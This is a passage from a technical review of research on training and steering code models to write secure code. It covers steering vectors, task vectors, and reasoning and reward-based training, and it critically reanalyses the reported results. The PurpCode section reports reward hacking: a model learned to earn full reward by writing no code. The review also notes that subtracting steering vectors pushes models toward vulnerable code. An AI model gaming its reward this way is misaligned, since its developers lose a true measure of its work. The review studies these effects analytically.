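These methods remove the need to write a constraint for each task, but they require training data, which constrained decoding was meant to avoid. Hu and colleagues call co-decoding "training-free", but this is true only of the base model, since the security model must be trained. The security model must also use the same tokenizer as the base model, and both have to run at every step. DeepGuard also needs training data to build its token table. With random values in the table, the joint rate on Seed-Coder-8B was 61.1%, slightly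 below the base model's. None of the three methods works through an ordinary text-only service.

DeepGuard sets its adjustment only once, so it can't adjust for a risk that appears later in the program. Updating the adjustment every 64 tokens made generation take 39% longer, and updating it at every token made generation take about 35 times as long.

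## Experiments that change a model's activations or weights directly

Decoding methods intervene after the model has scored the possible next tokens. Activation steering intervenes earlier, by adding a vector to the activations from which the model computes those scores. It leaves the prompt and the weights unchanged. Task-vector methods modify the weights by adding or subtracting the changes that earlier training runs made to them.

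### Finding a security direction

As a model processes a token, each layer updates a list of numbers called the activation. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, the list holds 4,096 numbers. To find a security direction, researchers feed the model matched secure and vulnerable programs, record the activations a at one layer l, and subtract one average from the other:

v = mean of a_l (secure) − mean of a_l (vulnerable)

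While the model writes new code, they add the vector at the same layer:

a_l ← a_l + α · v

The number α sets the steering strength, and a negative α pushes the model toward vulnerable code. Suppose an activation had only two numbers, averaging (3, 5) for secure programs and (1, 5) for vulnerable ones. The steering vector is the difference, (2, 0), so with α = 1 an activation of (1.5, 8) becomes (3.5, 8). The second number, which might encode the programming language, stays the same because its average did not differ between the two groups. This is why the programs in each pair should match in everything except security.

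*Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation*, from March 2026, calls its version of this method SCS-Code. The researchers showed a model both programs in a pair, labeled A and B, and asked it to choose one. They appended each answer in turn and recorded the activation at that point. Fifty pairs were enough for a stable vector. Vectors from Python, C++ and Java had cosine similarities of 0.58 to 0.95, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means the same direction. Because the vectors were similar, the researchers used the Python vector for every language.

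They tested six models on the CodeGuard+ tasks:

| Model | pass@1, unsteered | pass@1, vector added | Joint rate, vector subtracted | Joint rate, unsteered | Joint rate, vector added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 52.9% | 53.1% | 31.6% | 33.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 75.9% | 78.8% | 50.6% | 49.7% | 52.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 73.2% | 76.5% | 37.1% | 44.2% | 48.7% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 80.3% | 84.4% | 47.3% | 52.8% | 60.3% |
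| CodeLlama-7B | 68.1% | 65.7% | 42.9% | 42.1% | 48.2% |
| StarCoder2-7B | 73.0% | 72.9% | 42.2% | 45.5% | 46.4% |

Adding the vector raised the joint rate by 0.9 to 7.5 points, and only CodeLlama's correctness fell noticeably. The gains for the four models tested on CWEval were 1.1 to 3.3 points. Constrained decoding did better than SCS-Code on the CodeGuard+ tasks, which had hand-written constraints, but slightly worse on CWEval.

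Any disturbance might change what a model writes, so the researchers also added random vectors of the same length to Llama3.1-8B. The joint rate was 49.0%, about the same as without steering, so the vector's direction matters. However, the security vector barely raised the secure share of this model's working programs, from 61.5% to 61.9%. Most of the joint gain came from more programs working, which is unexpected for a vector meant to improve security.

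Stronger steering made the code more secure but less useful. At α = 3, Llama3.1-8B reached its highest secure rate, 67.4%, but its joint rate fell to 48.4%, from 49.3% without steering in the same experiment. Steering had no effect on some weaknesses, such as log injection, where nearly all of the steered model's programs worked but none were secure.

### Pushing toward vulnerable code

In a version of the A-or-B test, subtracting the vector changed more of Llama3.1-8B's choices than adding it did. The SCS-Code paper concludes that it is easier to steer a model toward vulnerable code than toward secure code. But in this test the model chose between two finished programs rather than writing one, and the results in the table above are mixed. Mistral and StarCoder2 were the only models on which subtracting the vector lowered the joint rate more than adding it raised it. On Llama3.1 and CodeLlama,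 both adding and subtracting the vector raised the joint rate slightly.

*Many Repairs, One Direction*, an October 2026 study of cryptographic interfaces, provides stronger evidence. These interfaces are the library functions that programs call to encrypt data, hash passwords and so on. Lu, Jayasundara and colleagues (2026) built 48,000 pairs of programs in Java, TypeScript, C# and Python, covering ten kinds of misuse. The programs in a pair differ in one decision, such as whether to hash with SHA-1 or SHA-256, or whether to derive a key with a fixed or random salt.

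The researchers averaged the activations over each program and subtracted the misuse version's average from the secure version's. The resulting "repair vectors" depended mainly on the kind of misuse. Vectors for the same misuse in different languages had an average cosine similarity of 0.61 to 0.69, depending on the model, compared with 0.10 to 0.13 for different misuses in the same language. The longest group of vectors averaged 14 to 22 times the length of the shortest, so a plain average of all the vectors would mostly reflect a few kinds of repair.

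Their method, CrypSteer, first scales every repair vector to length 1, giving u₁ to u_N, and then looks for an axis that fits all of them well:

v₁ = the unit vector v that maximizes (1/N) · Σ (uᵢ · v)²

This calculation also yields other axes, and because of the square, an axis and its reverse score the same. CrypSteer therefore picks the axis and sign that agree with the average repair for as many kinds of misuse as possible. It then scales v to the typical spread of activations at that layer and adds it to them. Each model has one vector for all languages and kinds of misuse.

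Lu and colleagues generated 6,000 programs per model and setting. They counted a program as valid if it parsed or compiled and made the required library calls with suitable arguments. They ran no unit tests, so "secure and valid" is a looser standard than the joint rate.

| Model | Secure rate, vector subtracted | Secure rate, unsteered | Secure rate, vector added | Secure and valid, unsteered | Secure and valid, vector added |
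|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.2% | 62.1% | 77.1% | 47.5% | 57.2% |
| CodeGemma-7B | 28.6% | 46.3% | 56.7% | 21.3% | 26.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.2% | 56.2% | 67.0% | 44.8% | 50.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 50.4% | 64.2% | 69.5% | 50.6% | 52.9% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 50.8% | 61.9% | 68.7% | 55.8% | 60.9% |

Adding the vector raised the secure rate by 5 to 15 points, and subtracting it lowered the rate by 11 to 29 points. The fall was larger than the rise on every model, perhaps partly because a model that starts at 62% has more room to fall than to rise. That can't explain CodeGemma, which started below 50% and still lost 18 points when the vector was subtracted, compared with a gain of 10 when it was added.

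Doubling the strength lowered the share of secure and valid programs on four of the five models. The standard for "secure" is also narrow. For example, the encryption alternative treated as secure is CBC mode, which leaves messages open to tampering unless the program adds a separate integrity check.

Lu and colleagues also rebuilt SCS-Code's vector from their own pairs. CrypSteer had a higher secure rate on all five models, and on four of them it also had a higher share of programs that were both secure and valid. But they used the same layer and strength for both methods, and SCS-Code might have done better with settings tuned for it.

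### Which parts of the model affect security

SCS-Code and CrypSteer add their vector at every step, whether or not the code is at risk. *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code* (2025) instead trains a probe for each type of vulnerability. The probe is a simple classifier that predicts from the activations whether the code is becoming vulnerable. At each token, the method adds the correction vector for a type only if the probe for that type predicts a problem.

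A successful probe shows that a model's activations contain information about security, but not that the model uses this information when it writes code. In *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation* (August 2026), Yan and Yao tested this distinction on the 1,024 attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one.

Yan and Yao first trained a probe on each head. They then took the 256 heads with the most accurate probes and switched them off one at a time, by setting the head's output to zero. Each time, they measured how much the model's preference for a secure program over a vulnerable one changed:

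Δ = [log P(secure) − log P(vulnerable)] with the head off − the same difference with the head on

The log probabilities are averages per token. A negative Δ means the head normally favors the secure program. Probe accuracy was almost useless for predicting a head's effect. For each of the five vulnerability types tested, the head with the largest effect ranked between about 65th and 250th by probe accuracy.

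The choice of heads also mattered for steering. At the best setting for each choice, steering at the heads chosen by effect reduced the share of programs vulnerable to cross-site scripting from 54.9% to 17.6%, while steering at the heads chosen by probe accuracy reduced it only to 52.9%. But the heads with large effects also influenced whether the code worked. On three of the five types, steering at the heads chosen by probe accuracy gave the better balance of security and correctness.

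These experiments provide some of the best evidence so far about what causes a code model's behavior, because the researchers changed one component and measured the result. They still don't fully explain why the unsteered model writes vulnerable code. Yan and Yao switched off heads one at a time, so they would miss heads that can compensate for each other, and they never tested heads outside the top 256. A vector that makes code more secure may also work indirectly. When the SCS-Code researchers asked a strongly steered Llama3.1-8B for help planning an event, it put more emphasis on a safe venue that complies with local rules. This is only one example, but it suggests that the vector may encode general caution as well as knowledge of vulnerabilities.

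### Steering for security and correctness together

Yan and Yao's own method, DuoSteer, adds a second vector to protect correctness. They built it from pairs of programs that were both secure but of which only one worked. Each vector goes to the heads that most affect its own property. For the output z of a head, the rule is:

z ← z + α_s · v_safe / σ + α_c · v_correct / σ

The security term applies only at the heads chosen for security, and the correctness term applies only at the heads chosen for correctness. Dividing by σ, the normal variation of the head's output, puts all heads on the same scale. A single vector trained to separate secure, working programs from vulnerable, broken ones did worse on all five types.

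CodeQL judged security and GPT-4.1 judged correctness. Llama-3.1-8B wrote one program for each of 274 questions:

| Vulnerability type | Vulnerable, before → after | Correct, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Path traversal (CWE-22) | 32.9% → 30.0% | 72.9% → 61.4% |
| Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) | 54.9% → 3.9% | 90.2% → 82.3% |
| Code injection (CWE-94) | 51.0% → 37.2% | 25.5% → 27.5% |
| Faulty certificate checks (CWE-295) | 5.9% → 7.8% | 41.2% → 60.8% |
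| Unsafe deserialization (CWE-502) | 64.7% → 0.0% | 58.8% → 94.1% |
| Average | 41.9% → 15.8% | 57.7% → 65.2% |

The paper's abstract gives an average "-26.9% vulnerability rate reduction" and a 7.5% gain in correctness, both in percentage points. In relative terms, vulnerable programs fell by about 62% and correct ones rose by 13%. The 26.9 figure appears to contain a sign error. The changes in the table average 26.1 points, and they average 26.9 only if the small rise for certificate checks is counted as a fall.

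Yan and Yao summarize the trade-off by multiplying the share of programs that are correct by the share that are not vulnerable. This equals the joint rate, the share that are both correct and secure, only if correctness and security are independent, but the two shares do set limits on the joint rate. For cross-site scripting, at most 45.1% of programs could have been both correct and secure before steering, and at least 78.4% were afterwards. The joint rate must also have risen for deserialization and certificate checks. For path traversal and code injection, it could have risen or fallen.

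The size of the gains is less certain, because the researchers used the test questions to choose the strengths and the number of heads separately for each vulnerability type. When they used other data to choose these settings, the combined score rose by 35 points for cross-site scripting and 73 for deserialization, but by only 1 for code injection, and it fell by 7 for path traversal. The deserialization result also depended on always picking the most likely token. Under ordinary random sampling, the steered model scored 39.6% instead of 94.1%, while the unsteered model scored about 10%.

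On Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the share of vulnerable programs fell by an average of about 13 points, half as much as on Llama. Listing pitfalls in the prompt, which requires no access to the model's internals, was a strong alternative in one case, cross-site scripting, where it cut Llama's vulnerable share to 15.7% and left 86.3% of programs correct. For deserialization, however, the same kind of prompt reduced the share of correct programs to 15.7%.

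### Changing selected neurons

Researchers can also use a model's internals to decide which weights to train. Thang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *GoodVibe*, ask a model to label programs as secure or insecure and measure how strongly each neuron affects the error L of that judgement:

score of a neuron = average of |∂L / ∂θ|

Here θ stands for the neuron's weights. GoodVibe picks the highest-scoring neurons in each layer, groups those that behave alike, and trains one shared update per group on examples of secure code. All other weights stay fixed.

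Thang and colleagues report up to 2.5 times as much secure code as the base models in C++ and Java, while training less than 1/4,700 as many parameters as full fine-tuning. The neuron scores measure influence on judging finished code, so the neurons that matter most when the model writes code could be different.

### Task vectors

A task vector is the difference between a model's weights after fine-tuning and before it. SecVecCoder, the method in *Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors* (July 2026), fine-tunes the same base model twice on SVEN's 803 pairs, once to prefer the secure programs and once to prefer the vulnerable ones:

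τ_sec = W_sec − W_base

τ_vul = W_vul − W_base

It then combines them:

W = W_base + τ_sec − θ · τ_vul

Suppose a weight of 0.50 becomes 0.53 after secure training and 0.46 after vulnerable training. With θ = 1.5, the new weight is 0.50 + 0.03 − 1.5 × (−0.04) = 0.59. If both training runs had moved the weight to 0.53, perhaps because both taught the model the same answer format, the new weight would be 0.50 + 0.03 − 1.5 × 0.03 = 0.485, and the subtraction would have undone a useful change.

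The second case is common with ordinary fine-tuning, where the secure and vulnerable vectors had cosine similarities of 0.33 to 0.77. SecVecCoder therefore trains with localized preference optimization, which concentrates on the tokens that differ. With this method, the similarities were −0.52 to −0.73 on the Qwen and DeepSeek models, so the two vectors pointed in largely opposite directions. On the StarCoder2 models, the similarities were close to zero.

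The trial used 17 CodeGuard+ tasks from the nine vulnerability classes in the training data. With θ = 0, which adds only the secure vector, the joint rate averaged 67.8% across six models. At θ = 1.5 it averaged 78.9%, the best of the strengths tested. The ideal strength varied between models, and the researchers found that high strengths could make programs stop working. These are the joint rates at θ = 1.5:

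| Model | Base | SafeCoder | SecVecCoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 66.5% | 77.9% | 90.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 60.0% | 75.3% | 96.0% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 57.6% | 69.4% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 66.1% | 79.3% | 68.2% |
| StarCoder2-3B | 61.2% | 64.5% | 74.8% |
| StarCoder2-7B | 58.2% | 68.0% | 70.6% |

SecVecCoder scored higher than SafeCoder on five models but lower on DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, with 68.2% against 79.3%. On that model, adding only the secure vector gave 64.0% and subtracting only the vulnerable vector gave 63.3%, both below the base model's score. The researchers suggest that a higher strength might help.

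With only 17 tasks, each is worth almost six points, so the gap between SecVecCoder and SafeCoder on DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B is about two tasks. The researchers chose θ = 1.5 using the same tasks on which they compared the methods, which favors SecVecCoder, but its 21-point lead over SafeCoder on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B is probably too large for this choice to explain. The finished model runs at normal speed because the change is already in its weights.

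### Larger models and other vulnerabilities

The models in the SCS-Code, CrypSteer, DuoSteer and SecVecCoder trials had between 1.3 and 16 billion parameters. Yan and Yao call it an open question whether the same heads would matter in much larger models, and outside researchers can't test this on closed models.

The test tasks were also short. As with SVEN's prefix, small disturbances at each token have more chances to break a longer program.

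In the DuoSteer trial, steering worked best for deserialization, where most training pairs replaced one dangerous function with a safe one. It worked poorly for path traversal and certificate checks, where most pairs shared no common fix. The trial tested only five vulnerability types, which is too few to establish a pattern, but if this one holds, steering will help least with flaws such as missing permission checks, where the right repair depends on the application.

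## Training on security reasoning and rewards, tested with working exploits

When the right fix depends on the application, a model has to work out what could go wrong before it writes the code. Reasoning models write out their thinking, so researchers can train that thinking directly. Researchers can also use reinforcement learning, in which a model writes programs, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to write programs like the high-scoring ones. Most of the studies below tested the trained models by running their code against hostile input.

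### SecPI

Wang, Mündler and colleagues published SecPI in April 2026. They had noticed that reasoning models can often avoid vulnerabilities when told to think about them, but seldom do so unprompted. SecPI tries to make this thinking a habit, in three steps:

1. A language model reads ordinary programming tasks and lists the CWEs that a solution might contain. The researchers applied this filter to a tenth of KodCode-V1, a large collection of such tasks, and kept 1,327 Python problems with at least one likely CWE.
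2. A teacher model, DeepSeek R1, solves each problem under a detailed security prompt. The prompt tells it to list the possible CWEs, draft working code, check the draft for each weakness and revise it.
3. The researchers fine-tune the target model on the problems together with R1's reasoning and code, but leave out the security prompt. The model thus learns to produce the security analysis in response to a plain request.

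The whole process cost less than $100 for a model with 32 billion parameters. In the earlier example of a function that greets a user by name, the trained model identified cross-site scripting as a risk and escaped the name, even though the request didn't mention security.

The teacher's prompt must leave the teacher to identify security risks itself. When the researchers named the relevant CWEs in the prompt, the untrained QwQ 32B wrote its most secure code, but training on reasoning produced this way worked much worse. They explain that the teacher treated the CWEs as given requirements and skipped the search for risks, which the target model needed to learn.

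SecPI's gain depends only partly on choosing security-relevant tasks. Training on KodCode problems that the filter had rejected as irrelevant to security still raised QwQ's joint rate on CWEval by 7.6 points, about half of the full gain. Training on self-contained contest problems, however, lowered the rate by 2.3 points.

These are the main results, before and after training:

| Model | CWEval joint rate | CWEval secure share of working programs | BaxBench joint rate | LiveCodeBench pass@1 |
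|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ 32B | 48.2% → 62.2% | 57.5% → 87.5% | 18.4% → 22.0% | 59.4% → 52.6% |
| Qwen 32B-D | 46.9% → 54.1% | 63.4% → 85.2% | 15.7% → 17.3% | 53.2% → 55.3% |
| Qwen 14B-D | 29.6% → 37.1% | 53.7% → 75.4% | 7.3% → 9.3% | 52.0% → 45.0% |
| Llama 70B-D | 40.8% → 49.2% | 60.9% → 79.8% | 8.1% → 10.1% | 53.8% → 55.3% |

The joint rate rose for every model on both security benchmarks, and the gains extended to vulnerability classes absent from training. The share of QwQ's reasoning on CWEval that contained some security vocabulary rose from 45.5% to 100% after training. The share that contained keywords for the weakness the task targeted rose from 14.5% to only about half. Where these keywords were missing, the model may have described the weakness in other words, or written secure code without identifying the exact risk.

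### Whether SecPI preserves correctness

With SecPI, LiveCodeBench pass@1 fell by 6.8 points for QwQ and by 7.0 for Qwen 14B-D, and rose by 1.5 to 2.1 points for the other two models. With one solution per problem, the small rises could be chance, but two falls of about seven points are harder to attribute to chance. The paper nevertheless says that SecPI "preserves functionality", and contrasts this with security reminders, which made o3 and o4-mini worse at programming. Both falls were larger than those the reminder caused in either OpenAI model.

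Correctness also fell on the security tasks. The paper does not list pass@1 for CWEval, but dividing the joint rate by the secure share gives an estimate. This estimate falls from about 84% to 71% for QwQ, and by about 5 to 11 points for the other three models. Out of 100 attempts by QwQ, working but vulnerable programs fell from about 36 to 9, while broken ones rose from about 16 to 29, which may well be a good trade-off. On BaxBench, the same calculation gives drops in correctness of about 1 to 4 points.

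Giving the untrained models SecPI's detailed security prompt is a strong alternative. It gave QwQ a joint rate of 60.7% on CWEval, and QwQ's LiveCodeBench score stayed at 59.4%. Training raised the joint rate by only another 1.5 points and lowered the LiveCodeBench score by 6.8 points. Training had a clearer advantage on BaxBench, where QwQ scored only 18.4% with the prompt, and on CWEval for the other three models, which gained 2.5 to 6 points over the prompt.

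The researchers suspect that QwQ lost correctness because models trained with reinforcement learning forget more under further training. This doesn't explain the equally large drop for Qwen 14B-D, which learned to reason by imitating another model. Most of QwQ's loss came from the first 437 training examples, and its LiveCodeBench score was roughly stable after that. When QwQ was trained on its own reasoning instead of R1's, it lost only 3.6 points, but its CWEval joint rate reached only 56.8%.

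SecPI also does not test R1's solutions before training on them, so some of the training code may be broken or vulnerable. The paper suggests filtering the solutions and mixing in ordinary programming examples, as SafeCoder did.

### PurpCode and the reward for writing nothing

In *PurpCode*, Liu, Diwan and colleagues (2025) trained models to write secure code and to refuse help with cyberattacks. Their method begins with rule learning, in which the model receives security rules that apply to a task and writes an analysis followed by an answer. For example, if the task is a program that reads a YAML settings file, the analysis should recommend `yaml.safe_load` over the riskier `yaml.load`. The researchers keep only the answers that pass automatic checks and fine-tune the model on them.

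Reinforcement learning follows. The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and each answer i receives a reward rᵢ. Training then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage Aᵢ more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If all the answers in a group earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from that group.

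For security tasks, the reward came from Amazon's static analyzer, CodeGuru. At first, any answer that CodeGuru didn't flag earned the full reward, and the model learned that it could always get it by writing no code. Liu and colleagues then reserved the full reward of 1 for answers that contained code and passed the analyzer. A refusal without code earned 0.8, and vulnerable code earned 0.

The revised reward blocks empty answers, but a program that passed CodeGuru's checks and did the wrong thing could still earn full marks on a security task. The security tasks, about 78,000 prompts, had no functional tests. Tests determined the reward only on a separate set of 46,000 programming tasks. PurpCode's training therefore rewards security and correctness on different tasks, just as SVEN and SafeCoder measured them on different tasks.

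In tests with a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, a nearly perfect score from an analyzer indicated very little about how much usable, secure code a model would write. On CodeLMSec, a benchmark that uses CodeQL to look for vulnerabilities, the secure rate rose from 39.6% to 98.4%. On the Python part of CWEval, which runs the code, the joint rate rose only from 48% to 52%. That gain is probably a single task, since all the scores reported for this part are multiples of 4%, which would fit a set of 25 tasks. SafeCoder, trained on the same model for comparison, scored 97.9% on CodeLMSec and 20% on CWEval.

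PurpCode largely preserved general programming ability. Its pass@1 score rose by 2.5 points on HumanEval+ and fell by 2.1 points on MBPP+, which are extended versions of HumanEval and MBPP.

Wang, Mündler and colleagues tested the 32-billion-parameter PurpCode on all of CWEval's languages and measured a joint rate of 30.9%, about half that of QwQ trained with SecPI. SecPI also used far less data, 1,327 examples compared with PurpCode's tens of thousands of prompts. But PurpCode started from Qwen2.5-32B, which is not a reasoning model, and the comparison omits that base model's score. The results are therefore good evidence that the SecPI-trained QwQ writes better code than PurpCode, but they don't show that SecPI's training improved its model more than PurpCode's did.

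### Rewards from a learned judge

Analyzers are slow, cover a limited set of weaknesses and often need code that compiles. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (Wu, Du and colleagues, February 2026) introduced SecCoderX, a method that replaces the analyzer with a trained judge. The judge is an 8-billion-parameter language model that takes a program and a CWE to look for, then writes an analysis and gives a verdict. It learned from collections of labeled vulnerable code, first by imitating GPT-4.1's explanations and then by reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts.

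On four detection benchmarks, the judge averaged 59.4% precision and 81.2% recall. About four in ten of the programs it flagged were not vulnerable, and it missed almost one in five vulnerable programs. GPT-4.1 did slightly worse on a combined measure of precision and recall, so the task is hard, but the reward still contains many errors.

SecCoderX combines the verdict with three other scores:

r = r_fmt + r_vul + r_len + r_vul · r_len · (1 + r_ast)

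The format score r_fmt is 1 if the answer marks its code as code. The security score r_vul is 2 if the judge finds no vulnerability and 0 otherwise. The other two scores compare the program with what the model wrote before training. The length score r_len is 1 if the new program is between 30% shorter and 50% longer, −0.5 if it is between 30% and 50% shorter, and −2 outside those limits. The similarity score r_ast runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the two programs' syntax trees match, ignoring variable names.

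Three invented programs illustrate the effect:

| Program | r_fmt | r_vul | r_len | r_ast | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged secure, similar to the original | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 7.6 |
| Judged vulnerable, similar to the original | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 2 |
| Judged secure, almost empty | 1 | 2 | −2 | 0 | −3 |

The product at the end of the formula keeps the model from gaining reward by deleting the code. But SecCoderX never runs a test during training. A program that uses the wrong variable has the same length and syntax tree as a correct one, so it receives no penalty, and the original program may not have worked either. Wu and colleagues used length and syntax trees in place of tests because writing tests for 24,000 varied prompts would have been too expensive.

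The reported relative improvement in the "Effective Safety Rate", a joint rate that gives partial credit for partly correct programs, is about 10%. In percentage points, the three models gained 2.0, 3.5 and 3.4, averaged over two benchmarks. One of these, CyberSecEval, has no unit tests, so another language model graded correctness. On the other, CWEval, which runs the code, the changes were −0.9 points for CodeLlama-7B, +3.9 for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and +1.4 for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. Pass@1 on HumanEval+, which tests general programming, rose by 2 to 3 points on all three models.

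SRCode, by Quan and colleagues, rewards individual tokens because a single score for a long program does not indicate which tokens made it secure. For each generated program, a teacher model marks the tokens that implement a protection, and each marked token receives a fixed bonus. If the teacher finds a vulnerability, SRCode divides a penalty equally among all the program's tokens. A general reward model adds its own score.

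Before this stage, the model learns to detect and repair vulnerabilities by ordinary fine-tuning. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the joint rate on CWEval's C and C++ tasks developed as follows:

| Training | Joint rate |
|---|---|
| None | 28.9% |
| Fine-tuning | 32.7% |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning without token rewards | 30.8% |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning with token rewards | 38.5% |

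Reinforcement learning helped only when it used the token rewards. The scores are multiples of 1/52, which suggests 52 tasks, so the last two rows differ by about four tasks. On the Python tasks, the full method raised the joint rate from 45.0% to 54.2%, slightly above the 52.0% of the 14-billion-parameter PurpCode. Correctness on HumanEval Pro, a harder version of HumanEval, rose from 65.9% to 69.5%. As with SecCoderX, the quality of the reward depends on how accurately a model evaluates code without running it.

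A combined reward can also contain a security term that has no effect. Sijwali and Saha (2026), in *SecureCodeRL*, trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model with a reward that gave correctness a weight of 0.6 and a clean report from the analyzer Bandit a weight of 0.4. They tested it on 20 contest problems. Bandit flagged no programs from any version of the model, including the one trained without rewards. Every version therefore scored 100% on security, and the test could not have shown a gain from the reward. Only one program passed any of its tests. Sijwali and Saha call the study a pilot and acknowledge that the security term did not distinguish between the models.

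### SecureVibe: training an agent that edits repositories

All the methods described so far train a model to answer a request with a program. An agent that works in a repository also decides which files to read, what to test and when to stop. SecureVibe, published in September 2026 by Wang, Peng and colleagues, trains these decisions too.

The researchers first compared GPT-5.6 Sol with the weaker Qwen 3.5 35B on SusVibes tasks that both had solved correctly. Qwen was less than half as likely to plan for the hidden security risk or test for it. Among GPT-5.6 Sol's 166 working solutions, being secure correlated with protecting against the actual risk (0.47), planning for it (0.29), and testing for it (0.20). Security work in general, whether or not it addressed the right risk, showed no such correlation, and general security testing was slightly more common in the insecure solutions. These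 results are correlational, and GPT-5.6 Sol itself labeled the behavior, but they suggest that an agent needs to identify the specific risk.

SecureVibe therefore begins with fine-tuning on four kinds of task:

- **Functionality-focused coding.** The agent receives an ordinary feature request with no details of the vulnerability.
- **Security-focused coding.** The request also names the relevant CWE or describes a known vulnerability.
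- **Security planning.** The agent reads the feature request and identifies the weaknesses it could introduce.
- **Security testing.** The agent learns which weakness is at stake and writes a test that tells a vulnerable implementation from a secure one.

MiniMax M2.7, a larger open-weight model, produced the examples by attempting each training task 20 times. The researchers kept coding attempts only if they passed both functional and security tests, plans only if they named the right CWE, and tests only if they separated the known vulnerable version from the repaired one. The final set had 1,648 examples, including only 95 plans and 110 security tests.

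### The graded reward and the hints

After this fine-tuning, the researchers tried two further kinds of training. One is reinforcement learning with a graded reward:

| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| No code change submitted | −1 |
| The change cannot be applied to the repository | −0.75 |
| The change fails the functional tests | −0.5 |
| The change works but fails the security tests | 0.5 |
| The change works and passes the security tests | 1 |

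Unlike PurpCode's reward, this one comes from running the code and requires security and correctness in the same solution. But it uses the same group comparison, so the effect of a reward depends on the other attempts. Suppose four attempts earn 1, 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5. Their mean is 0.375, so the two working but vulnerable solutions are above average and become more likely. If the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0.5, the mean is 0.875 and the vulnerable solution becomes less likely. An agent that rarely succeeds therefore learns mainly to write working code, and learns to avoid vulnerable code only once secure solutions are common.

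The other kind of training is self-distillation with hints. The same model plays both student and teacher. The student sees only the feature request x, while the teacher also sees security hints h. The student writes a solution y, and training reduces the difference between the two sets of predictions at every token:

L = Σₜ D( P(· | x, h, y_<t) ‖ P(· | x, y_<t) )

D measures the difference between two probability distributions, and training changes only the student's predictions. Suppose the student is writing code that opens an uploaded file. Without hints, the model assigns a probability of 0.1 to adding a check on the file's path. With a hint about paths that lead out of the upload folder, it assigns 0.6. Training moves the 0.1 toward 0.6, so that the model eventually writes the check without the hint.

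Hints that only named the CWE barely improved security, so the researchers used hints that included concrete attack inputs and the expected secure behavior. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote them with access to the security tests. The student never sees the hints, but the method needs a known vulnerability for each training task. Every token provides a training signal, even when all attempts fail. The final version also adds the graded reward, so its results do not isolate the effect of the hints.

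### SecureVibe's results

Two collections supplied both the training tasks and the validation sets. PatchEval-Gen asks for features in existing projects, and AutoBaxBench asks for new web backends. The researchers ran each version of Qwen 3.5 35B three times:

| Training | PatchEval-Gen pass@1 | PatchEval-Gen joint rate | AutoBaxBench pass@1 | AutoBaxBench joint rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3% | 13.3% | 33.7% | 18.5% |
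| Secure solutions only | 62.0% | 9.3% | 48.1% | 27.9% |
| Functional and security coding | 54.7% | 10.0% | 43.4% | 24.1% |
| All four tasks | 62.0% | 12.7% | 47.7% | 32.2% |
| All four tasks, then graded reward | 60.7% | 14.0% | 51.0% | 33.9% |
| All four tasks, then hints | 60.0% | 15.3% | 46.8% | 32.9% |

Training only on secure solutions did not reliably make the agent more secure. The joint rate rose by 9.5 points on AutoBaxBench but fell by 4 on PatchEval-Gen, even though more of the agent's code worked. Wang, Peng and colleagues conclude that the agent learned from these examples how to build features but not how to recognize risks. Replacing some coding examples with the few plans and tests, while keeping the total number of examples almost the same, raised the joint rate by 2.7 points on PatchEval-Gen and 8.2 on AutoBaxBench.

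The hints lowered correctness on both validation sets, by 2.0 and 0.9 points compared with the model trained on all four tasks. The researchers explain that hints can make the model prioritize security over function. Both drops are small compared with the variation between runs, and the hinted model was still correct more often than the untrained one.

The last two rows may also overstate the method's benefit. According to the paper's appendix, training with the graded reward and the hints used the 100 PatchEval-Gen and 420 AutoBaxBench tasks left over from fine-tuning. The validation sets are the same sizes, so the two models were apparently tested on tasks they had been trained on.

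BaxBench and SusVibes provide better evidence, because no training tasks came from them. On BaxBench, the model trained with the graded reward did best. Its pass@1 rose from 32.9% to 41.1%, and its joint rate rose by 6.9 points. On SusVibes, pass@1 rose by up to 13.6 points, and the hinted model had the best joint rate. Averaged over the two benchmarks, hints raised the joint rate by 4.8 points. The gains extended to vulnerability classes absent from training.

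General programming also improved. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, the untrained model solved 60.9%. The model trained on all four tasks solved 65.0%, the one with the graded reward 63.4%, and the one with hints 64.7%. SecureVibe avoided the loss on general tasks that SecPI caused in two of its four models.

The joint rate rose mostly because the agent wrote more working code. On AutoBaxBench, the untrained model produced about 15 working but vulnerable solutions per 100 attempts, compared with 17 after the graded reward and 14 after hints. On PatchEval-Gen, the figure stayed near 45 throughout. On CWEval, by contrast, SecPI removed most of the vulnerable programs and broke some working ones. About three in four working solutions on PatchEval-Gen were still vulnerable with SecureVibe, so a developer who accepts any solution that passes the functional tests there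 would benefit only modestly.

The paper also compares models by the difference between pass@1 and the joint rate, and reports a smaller gap for SecureVibe than for GPT-5.6 Sol on SusVibes. This comparison is not very informative, since a model that never writes working code would have a gap of zero.

Security on repository tasks has been hard to improve by other means. *PRECEPT* (2026) gives a coding agent a library of written security principles, which the agent revises based on its mistakes. On 184 SusVibes tasks, no version of the library made the code significantly more secure than it was without guidance, although the experiment could have detected only large differences. One reason the paper gives is that securing code in a repository requires knowledge of the project, which general principles cannot supply.

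### What exploit tests add, and what they miss

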